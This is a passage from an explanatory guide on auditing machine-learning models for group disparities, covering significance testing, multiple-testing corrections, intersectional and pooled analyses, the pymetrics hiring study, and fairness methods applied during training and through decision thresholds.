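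LinkedIn has a system that does this. One team holds the group information, which combines BISG estimates with self-reported answers. The system randomly changes some of those answers to protect the people who gave them. A product team holds the model's scores. The teams match their records in encrypted form, the first team adds up the scores without being able to read them, and the product team decrypts only the totals. The system then deletes the individual data. Meta also uses BISG with privacy protections to check who sees its advertisements.

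Both teams work for LinkedIn, so members still have to trust the company to follow its own rules. Encryption also can't stop managers from later changing the system to keep individual estimates. The audit plan should state who can use the group data, for what purpose and when they must delete it. Someone outside the product team should check that they deleted it.

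## Testing the model for disparities

Once the auditor has chosen a measure and a tolerance and checked the data, the test itself has five steps:

1. Set aside records that the developers never use to train or choose the model. These are the held-out data.
2. Run the model on them and calculate the chosen rate for each group, noting how many people each rate covers.
3. Calculate the gap between the rates or, for selection rates, the impact ratio.
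4. Calculate a confidence interval and a significance test, to see whether chance could explain the difference.
5. Compare the result with the tolerance in the audit plan.

Developers adjust a model to fit its training data, so results on that data are usually too favourable. Auditors should instead use held-out data, which played no part in training, from people who resemble those the model will assess. Results for past applicants for warehouse jobs, for example, are a poor guide to how a model will treat applicants for finance jobs.

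### The four-fifths calculation and the significance test

Suppose a hiring model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But even a model that favours neither group will recommend somewhat different shares of any two samples. The usual check is a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

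p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together. If the underlying rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 per cent of the time. By convention, a result outside that range is called statistically significant.

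The same ratio can pass or fail this test depending on the number of applicants:

| | Larger sample | Smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants recommended | 60 of 100 | 24 of 40 |
| Black applicants recommended | 45 of 100 | 18 of 40 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| p̂ | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Bottom of the z formula | 0.071 | 0.112 |
| z | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 1 to 29 points | −7 to 37 points |

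The interval in the last row is the gap plus or minus 1.96 × √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂].

Auditors who follow the US hiring guidelines usually look for both an impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by the other's) below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. In a very large sample, a trivial gap can be significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 60 and 58 per cent give a z of 2.9, although the impact ratio is 0.97. Other agencies could keep using the guidelines even if the EEOC rescinds them, according to the National Law Review.

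The z-test also works for error rates if the auditor counts only the relevant people. For the invented lender's false positive rates, those are the borrowers who repaid. The resulting z is 1.9, just short of significance. When the counts are very small, the z-test is unreliable, and Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly, is a better choice.

### What a non-significant result means

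A non-significant result doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally. In the smaller sample above, the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of 37 points. If the true selection rates were 60 and 45 per cent, a test with 40 people in each group would detect the difference only about 27 per cent of the time. The auditor would need about 173 people in each group to detect it 80 per cent of the time.

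To show that a gap is within the tolerance, the auditor should check that the gap's whole confidence interval is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points and selection rates near 60 per cent, this takes about 740 people in each group, even if the two observed rates are identical. A smaller audit can still find a large disparity, but it can't show that the gap is within the tolerance.

A significant z-test result is evidence that the rates differ, but it doesn't establish that the true impact ratio is below 0.8. In the larger sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.57 to 0.98, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the model recommends Black applicants less often, but not that it would fail the four-fifths rule with more data.

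### Testing many groups or positions

Each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 positions where the model favours no one, using the 5 per cent standard each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The same problem arises when a company repeats a test every month.

One simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent standard by the number of tests. It makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss many real disparities. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged results at or below a chosen level, usually 5 per cent.

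The correction uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the underlying rates were equal. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit equal to its rank, divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that result and every result ranked above it. With five invented positions:

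| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged without correction | Flagged with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

The second position exceeds its own limit but is still flagged, because the third is within its limit. The Bonferroni correction would have flagged only the first position. The fourth position hasn't been cleared, and the auditor could collect more data on it.

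### Combined groups

A model can pass by race and by sex but fail for a group that combines them. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants recommended | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| White applicants recommended | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All applicants recommended | 50% | 60% | 55% |

The impact ratio is 0.83 for Black applicants and for women, so both groups pass. It is 0.67 for Black women compared with any other group in the table.

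The number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and two categories of disability status make 80 groups, so 10,000 applicants would average 125 per group. Auditors can use an algorithm to search for the worst-treated group. One common score multiplies a group's share of all applicants by the difference between the overall selection rate and the group's own rate. In the table, Black women score 0.25 × (55 − 40) = 3.75 points, while all Black applicants and all women score 2.5 each. Weighting by group size keeps the search from returning a handful of people who were rejected by chance.

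If there are too many combinations of protected attributes to check one by one, the auditor can train a second model to predict the first model's rejections from those attributes alone. A decision tree, for example, might split applicants by age, then split the older ones by sex, and end with a group with an unusually high rejection rate. This method can miss the worst-treated group because it doesn't try every combination.

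The search also picks out groups whose results look bad partly by chance, so the auditor shouldn't test a group on the same records used to find it. A simple solution is to search for groups in one half of the held-out data and test them on the other half.

### How a pooled figure can hide disparities

Companies that sell hiring models often supply many employers, and an auditor might be tempted to combine all the results into one large sample. In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, researchers give the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented figures:

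| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule and each gap is statistically significant, but the pooled figures are identical.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the model selects 80 per cent of each group's applicants for the warehouse job and 20 per cent for the finance job. If 80 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 white applicants apply for the finance job, and the rest apply for the warehouse job, the pooled selection rates are 32 per cent for Black applicants and 68 per cent for white applicants. The Mantel-Haenszel test avoids this error by comparing the groups within each job and then combining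 the differences. Opposite gaps in different jobs can still cancel, so the auditor also needs to look at each job separately.

### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this problem in real hiring data. It covers 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022.

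Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. In the study, the model recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. The researchers treated everyone else as rejected, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to read them all.

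In an earlier analysis, pymetrics researchers had pooled the results and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same answer when they pooled their data, but a different one when they tested each position separately:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled rate ÷ white rate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
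| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications going to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

A position counted as adverse if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The last two rows use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The researchers note that the uncorrected results may matter as much for enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate a single employer.

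Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions. If the models had recommended them at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of those applications would have advanced. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figure is 29,320.

Some summaries of the study confuse applications with applicants. The headline of Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) refers to over 25 per cent of Black applicants, and Stanford HAI gives 26 per cent. In the paper, 25.9 per cent is the share of applications, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions.

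Testing by sex alone would have found an adverse impact on women in only 17 positions, which received 0.6 per cent of women's applications. When the researchers combined race and sex, 43.8 per cent of Black women's applications and 35.4 per cent of Black men's went to positions with an adverse impact on their group. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 25.9 per cent for all Black applicants, because the combined test compares each group's rate with the highest rate among more groups, some of them small, and that highest rate is more likely to be high by chance.

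Pooling by occupation also hid most of the disparities. Among computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants narrowly passed at 0.81, but 8 of the 48 positions tested had an adverse impact after correction. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors test each position separately. They point out that auditors who follow New York City's guidance on its hiring-audit law would apparently merge data from different positions and employers.

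### What the missing data leave uncertain

About 60 per cent of the applicants had no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, and applicants could decline to answer. The researchers had no names from which to estimate race. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so more than half of the 1,746 positions don't appear in the results for Black applicants.

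Bommasani and colleagues expect that these gaps make them undercount the affected applicants and positions. They are probably right about the totals. The percentages are less certain, because people who report their race may perform differently in the games from people who don't, which could make the measured disparities too large or too small.

The study also can't show that any employer broke the law. Showing adverse impact is only the first step in a US discrimination case, and the researchers had no data on whether the games predict job performance or whether a fairer test was available. Many of the applicants were outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule doesn't apply. The researchers write in the Stanford HAI article that the tools "increase racial bias", but they can't establish this without data on whom the same employers would have rejected without the tools. Harver,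 which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

### Why the company's own checks passed

The disparities are striking because pymetrics advertised its efforts to prevent them. pymetrics (2023) promised to "debias" every algorithm before use and to check it often afterwards, since a new pool of applicants could change the results. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) reports that the company had also released its testing software, audit-AI, for anyone to use.

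*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, an audit by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues that pymetrics funded in 2020, gives the most detailed account of the method. The company's software trained many candidate models for each job. It tested them on a "bias set" of past players of its games who had reported their sex and race, and rejected any model whose lowest group pass rate was less than 80 per cent of the highest. If no model passed, the company didn't deploy one. A data scientist then completed a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a colleague reviewed it.

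The auditors inspected the source code and the records of seven finished models. They confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and didn't use race or sex as an input. They also tried and failed to trick the software into approving a biased model, for example by supplying training data with too many white men. They then investigated the weakness of missing game data, which was more common among Black players. The software filled each gap with the median for all players. The auditors tried six other ways of filling the gaps on the one model for which they had full data, and the model still passed the four-fifths test unless the cut-off was very strict.

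The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but by agreement they didn't question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also didn't examine the annual checks on models already in use. Their findings and those of Bommasani and colleagues can both be correct, because the auditors checked whether the company followed its stated procedure before release, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to real applicants.

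A model could pass before release and fail in use for at least two plausible reasons. The bias set consisted of past players in general, who may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. The software also used the bias set to choose among candidate models, which favours models that do well on those players partly by chance. So although the set was separate from the training data, it wasn't fully held out in the sense of step 1. Neither study tested these explanations. A developer can guard against both problems by keeping another sample that isn't used to choose the model, and by testing again on the first real applicants for each job.

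### Repeated rejection by one company's models

Comparing groups doesn't show whether the same individuals are rejected everywhere. Suppose two employers each accept half the applicants from every group, so each has an impact ratio of 1. If their decisions are unrelated, a quarter of the people who apply to both will be rejected twice, but that rises to half if both employers use the same model.

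Bommasani and colleagues call rejection from every position a person applies for "systemic rejection". They compared how often it happened with how often it would happen if each position kept its rejection rate but decided independently. For a person who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the independent probability is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were rejected from all of them. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent would lead to about 3 per cent being rejected from all four. The observed rate was also higher than the researchers' more exact baseline for every number of applications they examined. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4 per cent of them, or about 21 people, were rejected every time. About 84 per cent of applicants applied only once, so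 they can't contribute to this finding.

This is partly because pymetrics reuses a person's game results for up to 330 days. Different models may weigh the results similarly, and 42 models served more than one employer. Someone who plays badly one day could therefore hurt their chances at several companies.

To find out whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939. Each of these applicants was recommended by at least 52 of the models. But when the researchers limited the simulation to models that each person might plausibly encounter, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

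The main difficulty is that some people may be rejected repeatedly because they are less suited to the jobs, and separate human recruiters might reject many of them too. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how much of the excess in repeated rejections comes from employers sharing a vendor. They compared their results with an experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that repeated rejections there closely matched the independent baseline. However, the experimenters had designed those applications to be about equally appealing, which removes one of the main reasons real employers would agree on whom to reject.

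An employer can't tell from its own records whether other employers also rejected its applicants. The model's vendor can measure this if it keeps the same identifier for each person across employers. An audit of a widely used hiring model should therefore report how often people are rejected from every position they apply for, alongside the results for each group.

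## Building fairness into the data and the training

Developers whose model fails a fairness audit can change its training data, its training process, or the decisions made from its scores. The next section covers the third option, which usually involves adjusting decision thresholds. The first two require control of the training process, which a company that buys a finished model usually lacks. But most of these methods need data on people's group membership only during training, so the finished model can work without it.

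### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts. A training procedure normally treats a mistake on one example as being as bad as a mistake on any other. With reweighing, a mistake on someone from group a with outcome y counts

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

times as much. P(a) is the group's share of all examples, P(y) is the outcome's share, and P(a, y) is the share with both. The top of the fraction is the share that would have both if group and outcome were unrelated. Combinations that are rarer than this get a weight above 1.

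Suppose an employer's records cover 100 people from each of two groups, and 60 in group A and 20 in group B have the positive outcome:

| | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Group A, negative | 40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Group B, positive | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 40 |
| Group B, negative | 80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 60 |

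After weighting, 40 per cent of each group has the positive outcome, so group membership alone no longer predicts it. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders introduced the method, and Amsterdam later used it on its welfare screening model.

Reweighing doesn't control what the model does, so a model that relies on years of experience can still select the groups at different rates if their experience differs. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) tested reweighing on four datasets and found that the models often kept substantial disparities. Like resampling, reweighing leaves biased labels uncorrected, although a wrongly rejected applicant from group B counts only three-quarters as much in training.

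### Training under a constraint

A constraint applies to the model's decisions instead of the records. For demographic parity, the training problem is

minimize err(h) subject to |s_g(h) − s(h)| ≤ ε for every group g

Here err(h) is the share of people that model h classifies wrongly, s_g is the selection rate of group g, and s is the overall selection rate. With two groups of equal size, each group's distance from the overall rate is half the gap between the groups' rates, so ε = 0.025 limits the gap to 5 percentage points.

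Ordinary training procedures minimize a single number and can't obey a separate limit. The Lagrangian, a standard tool of optimization, solves this by adding a charge for breaking the limit:

L = err(h) + Σ λ_k × (v_k(h) − ε)

Each group has two constraints, one against selecting it too often and one against selecting it too rarely. For constraint k, v_k is the measured difference in the direction the constraint restricts, and λ_k, which can't be negative, is the penalty weight on that difference. If the weight is too low, the difference remains because leaving it produces fewer errors, and if the weight is too high, the model loses accuracy to reduce a difference that was already small enough.

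### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues search for the right penalty weights for the fairness constraints by training a series of models. They describe the search as a game between two parts of the program, where one chooses the model to minimize L and the other chooses the weights to maximize it.

1. All prices start equal. The charges for selecting a group too often and too rarely cancel out, so the first model is an ordinary one.
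2. The model player turns the current prices into a cost for each possible decision about each person in the training data, then trains a model that minimizes the total cost.
3. The program measures how far the new model exceeds or stays within each limit.
4. The price player raises the prices of violated constraints relative to the others. It keeps a running total of each constraint's violations and sets prices in proportion to the exponential of that total, so a persistent violation quickly becomes expensive. A cap keeps the sum of the prices finite.
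5. The players repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither could improve its result by more than a small, preset amount.

The second step amounts to retraining on reweighted data. Suppose the model selects group A too often, and the current prices add 0.2 to the cost of selecting anyone in group A and subtract 0.2 for anyone in group B:

| | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Weight in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
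| Group A, positive | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group A, negative | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Group B, positive | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Group B, negative | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. As in reweighing, positives in group A and negatives in group B count for less. But reweighing sets its weights once, from the records, while the reductions method adjusts them based on how each model behaves. Any training procedure that accepts weighted examples will work.

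The same approach can enforce equalized odds or equal opportunity, but not predictive parity or calibration. This is because the last two concern the people who receive a particular decision or score, and that set of people changes with every new model.

### Why the result can be a mixture of models

A small increase in the penalty can make training jump from a model with too large a gap to one with a needlessly small gap. The method therefore returns an average of all the models it trained, because the average settles even when the individual models keep changing.

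Suppose the limit on the gap is 4 points. One model has a gap of 10 points and an error rate of 16 per cent, and another has a gap of 2 points and an error rate of 20 per cent. If the program uses the first model for a random quarter of applicants and the second for the rest, the average gap is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points, and the error rate is 19 per cent. A developer limited to one of the two models would have to use the second, with its error rate of 20 per cent.

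A random mixture of models is awkward to defend to applicants, since two people with identical records can get different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler version, which trains one model at each of a range of penalty weights and keeps the best. On test data, it performed almost as well as the mixture. Demographic parity with two groups requires searching over only one weight. With four groups there are three weights, or six for equalized odds, and the search takes too long.

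### Penalty terms and adversarial debiasing

With a penalty term, training minimizes error + λ × gap, where the gap is the measured difference in fairness between groups and λ is a weight the developer sets in advance. The developer tries different values of λ until the gap is acceptable. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that the results are sensitive to λ. A constraint is also easier to write into an audit plan, because it states the limit on the gap directly.

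Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but a selection rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold. Developers therefore often limit the difference between groups in average loss, a smooth measure of how wrong the predictions are, though equal losses don't guarantee equal selection or error rates.

Adversarial debiasing uses a second model, called the adversary. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a version by Zhang and co-authors in which the adversary predicts people's group from the first model's predictions. Training adjusts the first model so that it predicts the outcome well but the adversary predicts the group poorly.

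Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, use a gradient reversal layer to make people's protected attributes harder to identify from the network's internal representation. At each training step, the program calculates the adjustment that would help an adversary predict those attributes, then adjusts the shared part of the network in the opposite direction. This reduced the AUC of a test model that tried to identify the attributes from 0.75 without the layer to 0.54 at the strongest setting, which is close to guessing.

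Hiding group membership completely isn't always desirable. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model's predictions satisfy demographic parity if its representation contains no information about group, and equalized odds if the representation contains no such information among people with the same outcome. Developers who "remove demographic information" have therefore chosen a fairness measure, perhaps without noticing.

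### Results from recent benchmarks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on data about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care. These are average selection rates over 32 tasks with one protected attribute, where selection is the favourable decision:

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.9% | 34.8% | 14.1 points |
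| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 6.1 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 10.8 points |

Reweighing did better on average and was more reliable. It never significantly lowered the disadvantaged group's selection rate, while adversarial debiasing did so in 4 of the 32 tasks.

How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on how strict the constraint is. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compared ordinary boosted trees with versions constrained by Fairlearn, an open-source package that includes the reductions method. Parikh and colleagues tried to remove all information about group membership. Their results come from datasets in which they had widened the difference in base rates by deleting half the positive examples from the group with the lower rate.

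| Data | Method | Selection-rate gap | Predictive performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US income (Adult) | Fairlearn | 10.9 to 9.6 points | Accuracy 82.1% to 82.1% |
| Employment in Alabama | Fairlearn | 6.3 to 4.0 points | Accuracy 80.8% to 80.7% |
| US mortgages | Fairlearn | 19.4 to 17.7 points | Accuracy 78.0% to 78.0% |
| Dutch census | Removing group information | 30 to 1 points | AUC 0.90 to 0.71 |
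| Credit in Taiwan | Removing group information | 7 to 1 points | AUC 0.75 to 0.68 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Removing group information | 15 to 1 points | AUC 0.84 to 0.83 |

The Fairlearn results show no apparent loss of performance from a 20-point limit, but the ordinary models already met that limit on average. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much a 5-point limit would reduce performance.

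Closing the selection-rate gap widened the equalized-odds gap on four of the seven datasets, including the Dutch data, where it grew from 5 to 31 points. The equalized-odds gap shrank on the other three, including both X-ray tasks. When Parikh and colleagues instead removed group information only among people with the same outcome, the equalized-odds gap shrank on every dataset except a crime dataset with fewer than 80 records for part of one group. The AUC never fell by more than 0.03 with this method.

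Kenfack and colleagues built an adversary into a model that makes predictions for new tables without retraining. Across 120 tasks from US census data, its disparities were 32 to 75 per cent smaller than those of the strongest ordinary model of this type, and its accuracy was 2 to 11 per cent lower. On income data from Alabama, it matched or beat the reductions method on equalized odds by gender but did worse by age.

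On 12 other tasks, the reductions method lowered the AUC of boosted trees from 0.80 to about 0.70. Part of this drop may be because the method mixes yes-or-no decisions and so ranks people more coarsely than a score does.

Training-time methods may achieve less when the data are synthetic. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested them on synthetic records generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Of these methods, only the reductions method consistently improved fairness, and it helped less than changes made before or after training.

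### Why a constraint can fail on new people

Training enforces a fairness limit only on the training data, so it can favour models that meet the limit there by chance, especially when a group is small. Kliachkin and colleagues saw this when they predicted income in Virginia and tried to equalize the average loss across five categories of marital status. A model trained with a penalty met every limit on the training data but exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data.

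Error rates measured on the training data can be meaningless when a model is very flexible. If a network fits its training data perfectly, every group has an error rate of zero and a fairness constraint on those rates has nothing to correct. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, report that none of the computer-vision methods in one review used held-out data to measure the error rates they were supposed to equalize.

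An algorithm can also meet its constraint without improving fairness if the constraint is on the wrong quantity. When Kliachkin and colleagues predicted income in Oklahoma, the algorithm that best equalized the model's average loss on white and non-white people left selection and error rates about as unequal as ordinary training did. Another algorithm brought the two groups' true and false positive rates closer together. The rates' average distance from their mean fell from 15.5 to 10.8 points on test data, and overall error rose from 20.9 to 22.3 per cent.

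Agarwal and colleagues prove a high-probability guarantee for their method. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the developer chooses how small δ is, the mixture satisfies

|s_g − s| ≤ ε + (a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√n_g)

for every group in the whole population, where n_g is the number of training examples from group g. The mixture is also nearly as accurate as the best one that meets the original limit. A group with 400 examples has a margin about five times as wide as one with 10,000. For equalized odds, n_g counts only the group's members with the relevant outcome, so the margin is wider still.

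Unlike a result on training data, the guarantee covers people who weren't in that data, but it assumes that they come from the same population. The formula also leaves out constants that depend on how flexible the model is, so it doesn't give the auditor a number to compare with the tolerance. In practice, developers can set a stricter limit in training than the audit requires, then check the confidence interval for the gap on held-out data.

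### When fairness costs accuracy

A fairness constraint can't reduce the error rate on the training data, because ordinary training is already meant to find the model with the fewest mistakes. Whether the constraint lowers accuracy in practice depends on the fairness measure and on whether the labels are right.

Demographic parity has an unavoidable cost when base rates truly differ. If a model selects more people in a group than have the positive outcome, at least the surplus are mistakes. If it selects fewer, it misses at least the difference. Since both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates e_A and e_B must satisfy

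e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

where p_A and p_B are the base rates. In the reweighing example these are 60 and 20 per cent, so the error rates must add up to at least 40 points, however good the model is. If it selects 40 per cent of each group, each has an error rate of at least 20 per cent. If it selects 20 per cent of each, all the unavoidable errors can fall on group A. Equalized odds has no such minimum, because a perfect model satisfies it, but it can still cost accuracy when the model is imperfect.

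This reasoning fails if the difference in base rates comes from biased labels. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each group are qualified, but the employer overlooked 20 of those in group B and recorded only 30 as qualified:

| Whom the model selects | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone recorded as qualified | 100% | 90% |
| Everyone truly qualified | 90% | 100% |
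| Everyone recorded as qualified, plus 20 others from group B at random | 90% | 86% |

The last two models satisfy demographic parity, and both lose 10 points of accuracy when measured against the records. The model that finds the overlooked applicants actually makes better decisions, while the one that picks people at random is less accurate, though by less than 10 points. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the records and needs a better label, such as later job performance, to determine whether fairness reduces accuracy.

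### Levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues call it levelling down when a model meets an equality constraint by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other group. Their example is a cancer-screening model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each group has 100 cancers and the model finds 80 in white patients and 60 in Black patients. Its developers change some uncertain decisions about Black patients from low to high risk, and the model then finds 70 of their cancers. Changing more decisions would send too many healthy people for scans. The developers can still meet a strict equality constraint by making the model miss another 10 cancers in white patients. The true positive rates are then equal, but the model finds 10 fewer cancers in total and no Black patient is better off.

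Equality constraints encourage this because they require the rates to match but don't set how high they should be. Training then maximizes accuracy while keeping the rates equal. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two widely used packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In each example, the disadvantaged group's results improved and the advantaged group's got worse. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their tests, but they call it zero-sum and reserve "levelling down" for cases where nobody gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues also discuss a review of computer-vision methods, most of which fit this narrower definition because they lowered the true positive rate for every group.

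Whether the advantaged group's loss is avoidable depends on the kind of decision. If an employer has 20 interview places, giving one to an applicant from group B means taking it from someone else. But a lender with enough money to lend to every creditworthy applicant doesn't help group B by refusing more of group A.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones, such as a true positive rate of at least 75 per cent in every group. The reductions method can handle this kind of limit too. Raising the worse-off group's rate usually reduces overall accuracy more if the other group's rate is not lowered, because training then has to change decisions the model made with higher confidence.

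Chen and colleagues applied the best of their eight methods only to the disadvantaged group, leaving decisions about the other group unchanged. Compared with applying it to everyone, accuracy did not differ significantly in 28 of 32 tasks, and the model selected about one percentage point more people overall. However, the gap in selection rates between the groups was significantly larger in 16 tasks. This approach also uses people's group membership to make decisions, so a US employer that applied it by race or sex could face a disparate treatment claim.

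A report that gives only the gap can't reveal levelling down. Auditors should ask for each group's rates before and after the change, along with the number of people who gained or lost a favourable decision.

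## Adjusting decision thresholds and comparing alternative models

Developers who can't retrain a model, perhaps because they bought it, can still change how they turn its scores into decisions. They can also compare it with other models and switch to one with a smaller disparity. Setting thresholds by group requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, while comparing models requires group information only for testing.

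### A threshold for each group

The method Hardt and colleagues proposed needs only the score, group and true outcome for each person in a test sample. It doesn't need the model's features, so it also works on a vendor's model.

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict repayment, and a positive decision means granting a loan. The true positive rate is then the share of applicants who would repay that get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of applicants who would default that get one.

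| Lowest score approved | Group A: repayers approved | Group A: defaulters approved | Group B: repayers approved | Group B: defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 650 | 80% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 600 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

A group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Group A's curve is higher because the score separates repayers from defaulters more accurately in that group.

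Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. The lender draws a horizontal line across the plot and uses the threshold where the line crosses each group's curve. For a true positive rate of 80 per cent, the thresholds are 650 for group A and 600 for group B. The lender would then approve 30 per cent of the defaulters in group A and 50 per cent of those in group B.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot. These two curves meet only at the corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. The lender can get around this by randomizing between two thresholds, which puts a group on the straight line between two points on its curve. To match group B's results at 650, the lender approves everyone in group A who scores 700 or more, tosses a coin for scores from 600 to 699, and refuses the rest:

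True positive rate = 50% + ½ × (90% − 50%) = 70%

False positive rate = 10% + ½ × (50% − 10%) = 30%

Randomizing can take a group to any point between its curve and the diagonal, where decisions are no better than chance. It can't take a group above its curve, so the group with the least accurate scores limits what the lender can achieve for everyone. Compared with a threshold of 650 for all applicants, the coin toss levels down, because it denies loans to 10 more of every 100 repayers in group A and changes nothing for group B. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds makes the lender bear the cost of poor predictions and so encourages it to improve them, but here creditworthy people in group A also lose loans.

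The team estimated the cost to a lender using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting on any account.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

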